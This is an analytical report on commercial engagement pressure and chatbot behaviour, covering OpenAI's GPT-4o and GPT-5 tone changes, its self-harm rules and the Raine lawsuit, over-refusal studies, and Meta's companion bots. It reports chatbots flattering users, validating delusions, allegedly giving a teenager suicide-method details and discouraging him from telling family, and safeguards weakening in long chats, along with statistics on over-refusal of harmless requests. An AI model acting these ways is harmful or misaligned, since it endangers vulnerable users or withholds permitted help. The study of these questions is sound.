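People may keep using a chatbot even when they worry that it flatters them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* draws on interviews with 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support, and on diaries that some of them kept for four weeks. Participants worried about one-sided validation and dependence, but these worries rarely led them to stop. Many had few alternatives. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. The study recruited people who already used a chatbot at least once a week, so it was likely to find more who stayed than who left.

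### Counting who comes back

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions to return, while Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues studied people who had agreed to a series of conversations. None of them observed whether flattery changed how often people chose to return. Chai and OpenAI have counted real visits, Chai in its 30-day tests and OpenAI in its test of its April update, but neither company varied flattery alone.

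A company that runs a homework chatbot could test whether flattery brings students back by giving a random half of them candid comments on their essays and the other half the same corrections with unearned praise. It would need to count how many return the next day, after a month and after a term, because students may enjoy the praise only until they see their grades.

An average return rate can hide a change in which users come back. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students using a candid chatbot return after a month. In an equally large group using a flattering one, praise keeps 40 anxious students who would otherwise have left but drives away 40 who wanted honest criticism. Retention is 30% in both groups, so the company might conclude that flattery makes no difference, even though the students who return to the flattering chatbot are more likely to depend on it.

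## ChatGPT after GPT-5: a safer tone and a growth target

In August 2025, just over three months after withdrawing the flattering April update, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people.

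### How much safer GPT-5 was

The child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to the condition, such as an eating disorder, instead of just recommending a crisis line. However, it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

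The MIT lab that had run the 28-day study with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better. The model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, the problem most closely tied to heavy use.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October and published its own results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across the topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with each other on what counted as undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. In an automated test on emotional reliance, 97% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 50% for the August version.

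The model that users first called cold failed half of these deliberately hard cases, so its distant tone had not made it good at handling attachment. A warm reply can also handle attachment well. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and encourages them to connect with others. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier, which might help the user reflect but also invites another message.

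### Complaints of coldness and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users felt they had lost a friend. The backlash surprised Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and changed how OpenAI planned to retire models, according to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview published soon after the launch.

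OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

A company worried about cancelled subscriptions would have done the same, but so would one that wanted to make amends for disrupting its customers' routines without enough notice. Limiting the older model to subscribers doesn't reveal the company's motive, because subscribers were both the people whose departure would cost it most and the ones with the best claim to a product they had paid for.

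### The "Code Orange" message

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent announcement to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

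A company can reach such a target by attracting new people or by getting existing users to come back more often. If *W* is the number of weekly users and *d* is the average number of days a week that each one opens ChatGPT, then:

daily active users = *W* × *d* / 7.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If they opened it on 3.5 days a week on average (an invented figure), it had 400 million daily users and needed 20 million more. It could get them by adding 40 million weekly users with the same habits, or by having each existing user open ChatGPT on one extra day about every six weeks. A slightly more appealing tone could plausibly produce that extra use.

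This is the clearest public evidence of engagement pressure on ChatGPT's tone, because one message linked a complaint about the safer model to a usage target. But the newspaper paraphrased the remark about connecting with users and described only one of the goals. Turley might have wanted to restore warmth while keeping the safeguards. The account doesn't show that he asked anyone to weaken them, and OpenAI's October update improved the model's scores on safety tests.

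OpenAI had also begun responding to complaints before this message, when it restored GPT-4o in August. The growth target was set in October, so it can't explain that decision, though it may have influenced later ones.

After a second alarm, Sam Altman asked staff to focus on personalisation, speed and reliability, and paused work on other projects, including advertising, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. OpenAI put the chatbot's appeal ahead of a new source of income, at least for a time. Business Today (2026) reported 10% growth for ChatGPT after the code red. By late February, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Neither figure shows whether the company met its 5% goal, which was for daily users and ended in December.

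### How many people showed signs of distress

In the same month as the Code Orange, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These estimates are rough because even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. Suppose 500 of every 1 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others would give a total of 700, or 0.07%. That total looks reasonable, even though three in seven of the people counted are errors and 100 real cases are missing. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

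The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* put the number of people affected at about 3 million a week. That matches the sum of the two groups above plus the 0.15% of users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. But the groups overlap, so the sum counts some people more than once.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone may have been unwell before using the app, and a person with signs of mania may have received a good reply. But a weekly count misses people whose symptoms appear in other weeks. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people will never have a crisis, but they may be more vulnerable to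 a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

Gaining or losing every user with heightened attachment would barely affect progress toward the growth target. In the example with 400 million daily users, the company needed 20 million more, over sixteen times the estimated size of that group.

### Warmth as a setting, and the end of GPT-4o

In mid-October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users can now choose a personality such as "friendly", and OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says the subscribers who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

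With settings like these, OpenAI doesn't have to find one tone that suits hundreds of millions of people. Someone who wants blunt answers can avoid compliments that another person enjoys. But people prone to dependence may be especially likely to choose the warmest setting. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment covers all users together, so it doesn't show whether attachment is more common among those who choose a friendlier chatbot.

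On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks. It explained that the new personality options were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of roughly 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people chose it on a typical day. GPT-4o had returned only for subscribers, who numbered over 50 million, so that would be nearly 2% of the people who could choose it.

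TechRadar described fresh anger among users at losing GPT-4o again. Some panicked and started building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would be frustrating but withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned. Outside developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. OpenAI also removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT a month later, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

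OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is evidence against the idea that the company would keep any model that made people return. OpenAI disappointed some of its most devoted users and did not give in a second time. But the decision put little of its total usage at risk, and by then it could offer a friendlier GPT-5.2 as a substitute. The evidence would have been much stronger if half of ChatGPT's users had still preferred GPT-4o.

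### From the Replika dispute to a plan for erotica

OpenAI argued internally about users' emotional attachment to chatbots two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, outside developers could build products on its language model, including Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

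Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

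In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, in keeping with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The investor Mark Cuban predicted a crisis of trust among parents and schools (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). Altman defended the decision, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

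OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. All eight members warned against the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and believed minors would gain access to the feature. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature, which it planned to limit to text.

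Checking ages was a serious obstacle because OpenAI's software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have treated about 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week as adults. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

OpenAI delayed the launch of erotica in ChatGPT from December 2025 to early 2026, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, says engineers found it hard to train a model to write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. It also reports that some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission, and that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

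OpenAI said it would first conduct long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult-content feature still had no launch date in September.

It is unclear how much a wish for more engagement motivated the plan. Altman announced it around the time of the Code Orange, and Replika's history suggested that erotic companions could attract devoted, paying users. But the argument for adult freedom went back at least five years at OpenAI, and users had complained about needless refusals. When the company shelved the plan, commercial interests weighed against engagement, because investors thought the feature could harm OpenAI's reputation more than the revenue would justify.

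### Advertising and flat revenue

Advertising in ChatGPT has meanwhile expanded quickly. Advertisers in a single US market could buy ads in April 2026, and by 24 September OpenAI listed 63 countries, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some agencies complained the ads weren't performing well.

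In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. That figure assumes that recent sales will continue for twelve months, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether the holiday pace will last.

At the earlier rate of $2 billion a year, advertising brings in less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users. Someone on the $8-a-month plan pays $96 a year, about as much as ads earn from 50 average users. Ad revenue per user varies widely between countries, and the average includes subscribers who see no ads. Still, the comparison suggests that keeping subscribers matters more to OpenAI for now than showing free users a few more ads.

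OpenAI's total annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below internal expectations. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes these figures to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". The company plans to go public in 2027, so it has a strong reason to show growth before then.

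This doesn't necessarily put pressure on OpenAI to make ChatGPT warmer. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and the tester whose criticism Forlini quotes preferred a rival model for coding. Competition is especially strong for business customers, who have little use for a chatbot that acts like a friend. In March, OpenAI's investors were more interested in a "super app" for work than in erotica. But advertising still gives OpenAI a reason to want more visits from free users.

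### What a returning user shows

OpenAI bases its case for more choice on respect for adults. Someone who writes dark fiction or prefers an affectionate tone shouldn't have to accept a chatbot designed for the most vulnerable user. OpenAI also treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and it is often right, since a person who gets a clear explanation of one tax form will probably come back with the next.

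Krueger, who had tested the model during the Replika dispute, sees a danger in training chatbots to keep people coming back. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said OpenAI was operating "somewhat like a social media company", despite what it told investors and politicians about artificial general intelligence.

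Another criticism arose in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the launch amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults, because harm is profitable.

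Elgan's argument is weak where adults knowingly want something unsuitable for a 14-year-old, such as a romantic story, but stronger where the chatbot hints at feelings nobody asked it to have. Despite the restrictions, Common Sense Media rated the teenage version an unacceptable risk in October after finding failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

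The argument from choice is also weaker for people whose wishes change as they use the product. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, some participants grew more attached while enjoying the conversations less. Someone like this might choose the friendly setting every day and still be worse off.

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company's reading of return visits would be more convincing if daily use rose by 5% while the share of users with heightened attachment stayed at 0.15%. If that share rose to 0.2% of 800 million weekly users, another 400,000 people would have heightened attachment.

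## OpenAI's self-harm rules: from refusing to staying in the conversation

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines called for the model to refuse requests for content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. By May 2024, OpenAI was instructing the model to listen, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation when a user mentioned suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, argue in a lawsuit that OpenAI made this change to increase engagement. OpenAI may also have made it to protect users, because a refusal can leave a person in distress alone.

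### The rules from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's first guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022, four months before its release. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the Raines' law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, reproduces the guidelines' list of such content. The list includes self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and the suggested reply is "I can't answer that".

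OpenAI wrote these guidelines for human reviewers. It explained that the reviewers used them to rate sample replies and that the model generalised from the ratings. The guidelines therefore influenced how ChatGPT answered a message about suicide but did not determine its exact answer.

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, the *Large Language Model Spec*, on 8 May 2024. It separates rules, which users and outside developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Under one rule, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in the example given it refuses to describe suicide methods. Under a default for conversations about mental health, the assistant should make people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable, but it "should not change or quit the conversation".

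OpenAI (2025) revised the Spec on 12 February 2025 and placed self-harm in a section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm kept the highest level of authority. OpenAI added that the assistant should always tell the user to seek immediate help if they are in imminent danger.

The revision also changed the default in two ways that help the Raines' argument. It replaced "should not" quit the conversation with "should never", and it softened the advice on referrals. Under the 2024 draft, the assistant was to encourage people to seek support, but under the 2025 version it is to "gently encourage" them to consider doing so "when appropriate".

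On 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) extended the Model Spec's self-harm rule to signs of delusion and mania and added guidance on supporting users' relationships with other people. A December update added principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models from several developers against those rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

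### The Raines' argument

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in, and never ended a conversation. They sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

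In their amended complaint, the Raines added the claim that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened their time on it. They say the company therefore dropped the refusal rule five days before it launched GPT-4o, then weakened its protections again in February 2025. They also point out that ChatGPT firmly refused to reproduce copyrighted books, which shows that OpenAI had the technical means to make it refuse. But refusing to reproduce a book puts nobody in danger, while refusing to talk with someone who is suicidal could.

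The Raines cite Adam's own use as evidence of the effect. He went from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours a day by March 2025. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, reports a few dozen chats a day in January and 300 a day in April. The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

These figures show that his use grew after the February revision, but not that the revision caused the growth. The Raines date the first discussions of methods to January, and someone whose condition is getting worse may write more regardless of the rules. It is also unclear when either version of the Spec changed ChatGPT's replies. In May 2024 OpenAI said that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the draft came from documents already used in training. In February 2025 it acknowledged that its public models did not yet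 fully reflect the Spec.

### How fairly the complaint describes the rules

The Raines are right that OpenAI moved from refusal towards conversation, but they and the news alert overstate how much protection it removed.

| Claim | What OpenAI wrote | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Overstated |
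| In 2024, engagement became the "primary directive" | Staying in the conversation was a default, which ranked below the ban on encouraging self-harm | Wrong about the ranking |
| In 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content | Self-harm is not on that list, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it is in another section | Accurate but incomplete |
| In 2025, OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement (*News Alert*) | The ban kept the highest level of authority | Wrong |

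The Raines' reading of the 2022 wording has some support, because "depicts" could cover much ordinary talk about suicide. But a user who writes that life feels pointless has not clearly requested such content. A refusal was also not the "hard stop" the complaint describes, since the user could send another message.

The complaint's long quotation of the 2024 default stops just before a sentence that refers readers to the rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm, though the complaint mentions that rule elsewhere. Its account of the 2025 text is fairer than the news alert's because it acknowledges that the ban remained but argues that it was ineffective.

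The Raines' stronger objection is that OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions and not to ask about a user's purpose when deciding whether to refuse an ambiguous request. In the February 2025 text, this instruction concerns illicit behaviour and applies only if no other rule forbids the answer. Even so, a model that assumes good intentions behind each new question could fail to connect it with a disclosure the user made weeks earlier.

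### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published the post *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" and described safeguards it hoped to improve.

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company argued that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards.

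The complaint itself quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's claim about his history. But ChatGPT may still have made that earlier risk worse. The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing what ChatGPT wrote after each one. These arguments concern the cause of Adam's death and don't explain why OpenAI changed its rules.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others on 3 February. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines opposed it. By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen such lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

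On 1 December 2026, the coordinated group included 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

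Courts have divided on similar questions. According to National Law Review, a California court treated Facebook as more like a service than a product, and a federal court examined each disputed feature separately. National Law Review also reports that the judge in a case against Character.AI, which runs a companion app, treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on its design.

### Clinical reasons to keep talking

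*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. Many people still fear that talking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head.

Some evidence also suggests that conversation can help during a crisis. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes* (2007), Gould, Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines and found that they were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. The callers also spoke to trained counsellors, who can assess the danger and send help. The research supports talking openly about suicide but doesn't show that hours of conversation with a language model are safe.

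OpenAI employees told the New York Times that users found it jarring when ChatGPT cut off a conversation about self-harm. This is a plausible welfare concern, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as rejection. A product team worried about losing users would also want to know about this reaction.

Some clinicians want the chatbot to say much less. In a September 2025 open letter, a group of them recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts with a short message explaining that it isn't human and can't give the help the person needs. The message would then urge the user to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text the 988 crisis line.

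OpenAI's February 2025 Spec labels a similar reply a violation. In it, the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and mentions the crisis line. The reply OpenAI prefers starts with sympathy and gives more detail about where to get help. The clinicians' letter is therefore evidence against long supportive conversations, but it doesn't support the bare "I can't answer that" of 2022, which doesn't tell a person in danger where to get help.

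### What internal records could show

The public sequence of events doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted to protect users or keep them talking, because either aim would lead it to replace refusals with sympathetic replies, and people would probably stay longer. The date of the first draft is also weak evidence of motive. The Raines see the draft as preparation for a more engaging model, but a company about to launch a major model also has reason to publish its rules.

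OpenAI's stated reasons for the February 2025 revision, given in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, were customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom, not crises or engagement. The revised Spec does contain one commercial argument. OpenAI gives outside developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The passage is about other companies' products, but OpenAI competes in the same market.

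Legal risk is another possible motive, since the Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That risk could have led the company to favor refusals, to avoid responsibility for advice, or fuller replies, to avoid the accusation that ChatGPT abandoned someone.

Drafts of the May 2024 default would be the most direct evidence, especially if they showed who proposed the words about not quitting and what reason they gave. It would also help to know whether OpenAI consulted clinicians before or after it chose the wording.

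Test results could be just as informative. Suppose OpenAI compared a brief referral with a longer supportive reply, and 12 of every 100 users contacted a crisis line after the referral, against 8 after the longer reply. Suppose also that users who got the longer reply were more likely to return to ChatGPT the next day. Choosing the longer reply would suggest engagement pressure, unless staff had other evidence that it kept people safer. If the longer reply did better on both measures, choosing it would not be evidence of either motive.

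The plaintiffs can seek such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The February 2026 order barred motions about discovery until the court assigned a judge to the coordinated cases, which may have delayed the records' release.

### Why longer conversations are riskier

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

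A language model bases each reply on the text that came before, so a long, intimate or despairing conversation can influence it more than a single message would. It can also process only a limited amount of text. According to the February 2025 Spec, when a ChatGPT conversation exceeds this limit, the software drops some of the history and keeps what seems newest and most relevant. The dropped messages could include an early disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

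The Raines cite test results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but scored 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The second test also used harder examples, so length may account for only part of the drop. Still, a developer who had seen only the first result would have been far too confident in the model.

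Longer use would raise the risk even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% over 30 replies and 26% over 300. If the failure rate rises to 0.5% after the first 100 replies, the chance of at least one failure over 300 replies becomes 67%. These probabilities are invented, and real failures tend to cluster in particular conversations. But the example shows how a feature that encourages longer chats can increase danger even when the safety rules stay the same.

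This makes the instruction never to quit risky, because its effect depends on the quality of later replies. Staying may help someone who would otherwise be alone, but it also extends the conversation into the later part, where OpenAI has found its safeguards less reliable. A company that tests a more engaging version should check how often safety failures occur at each conversation length.

The Raines call OpenAI's explanation a distraction from its decision to remove the refusal rule. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, sometimes even in the first exchange. If the chat logs confirm this, degradation can't explain those replies.

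OpenAI says it has since trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over many messages, so that it can refuse a request that would look ordinary by itself, then try to calm the situation and guide the user towards support. This addresses the Raines' objection about ambiguous requests.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That is high, but a failure rate of up to 5% would still matter to someone who talks to ChatGPT every night.

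### Partial answers in GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works badly when the intention is unclear. For example, a question about how burglars defeat a common door lock might come from a burglar or a worried tenant.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow, and training judges the reply's content instead of guessing at the user's motives. One score measures helpfulness, *h*, another measures safety, *s*, and the reward is their product:

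*R* = *h* × *s*.

The table applies this to the question about locks, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for breaking in | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The lock's general weakness and how to fix it | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a very unsafe reply scores low however helpful it is. A flat refusal also scores poorly, which pushes the model toward replies that are both useful and safe. When a user asks about suicide methods, that means withholding the information but responding to the distress, much like the example in the May 2024 Spec.

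Yuan and colleagues found that this training made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than models trained to refuse. Safety improved most on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and the remaining failures were less severe. These results come from the company that sells the model, and the method mainly targeted subjects such as biology and computer security, not emotional crises.

Safe completions alone did not solve the problem of self-harm conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the original GPT-5 met the company's standards in 77% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 91% after further training aimed at such conversations. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

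### What strictness costs

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of them, and one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38%. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues compared many models and found that those that rejected a larger share of harmful requests usually rejected a larger share of harmless ones too. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. These models are old, and GPT-5's results suggest that better training can weaken the link.

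Refusals are unpopular with users. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 contests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary replies, and less often than admissions that the model lacked the ability to do something. They did better when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and suited to the context. A company that wants to please users therefore has a reason to make refusals both rarer and better. The votes don't show whether anyone stopped using a model because it refused.

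Sam Altman acknowledged a similar drawback in October 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised that ChatGPT would respond in a more human-like way for those who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

A strict rule on self-harm could affect far more people than it is meant to protect. OpenAI estimates that about 150 in every 100,000 weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a filter ends any conversation that seems to involve self-harm and wrongly stops 2% of everyone else, such as nurses, novelists and grieving relatives. For every 100,000 users, it would interrupt about 2,000 by mistake, or 13 for each person at risk. Most of the commercial benefit of a looser rule would therefore come from no longer interrupting those 2,000 people,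 and little from the suicidal conversations themselves.

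## Meta's companion chatbots: complaints that safety rules made them boring

A few months before OpenAI told its model to stay in difficult conversations, Meta staff were arguing about whether the company's chatbot characters should flirt with users, and with which users. The characters appear in the same inbox as messages from friends on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, so nobody has to download them. Meta introduced 28 of them in autumn 2023, many linked to celebrities. In July 2024, Meta (2024) began opening AI Studio, a tool for building characters, to people in the United States. Thousands of characters are now available, most of them made by users.

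Mark Zuckerberg sees a large market for companion chatbots. He has said that most people have fewer friends than they would like and that chatbots will probably add to their social lives without replacing human relationships (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*).

### What the New Mexico filings show

New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta emails and messages for a consumer protection lawsuit that Meta later lost. A court filing made some of them public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them.

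In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because such a product "sexualizes minors". Other safety staff objected to building any companions for romantic and sexual interaction.

The documents include no message or memo written by Zuckerberg, so his views appear only as other people recorded them.

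| Question | Position attributed to Zuckerberg | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| May adults create romantic characters under 18? | No | An employee whose name is redacted |
| May teenagers have explicit conversations? | No, at least for younger teenagers | The same employee |
| May adults have "racier" conversations about sex? | Yes | A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 |
| Should parents be able to turn the chatbots off? | No | Two employees, in messages from March 2024 |

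According to the meeting summary, he also thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and that the "narrative should be framed around" principles of "choice and non-censorship". However, he apparently sided with Sinha and Davis on the question they had raised.

One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The same exchange included a reference to work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to talk to.

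Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach was unwise. He worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". The email shows that a senior executive thought teenage demand might be strong, but not that anyone at Meta approved the product for that reason.

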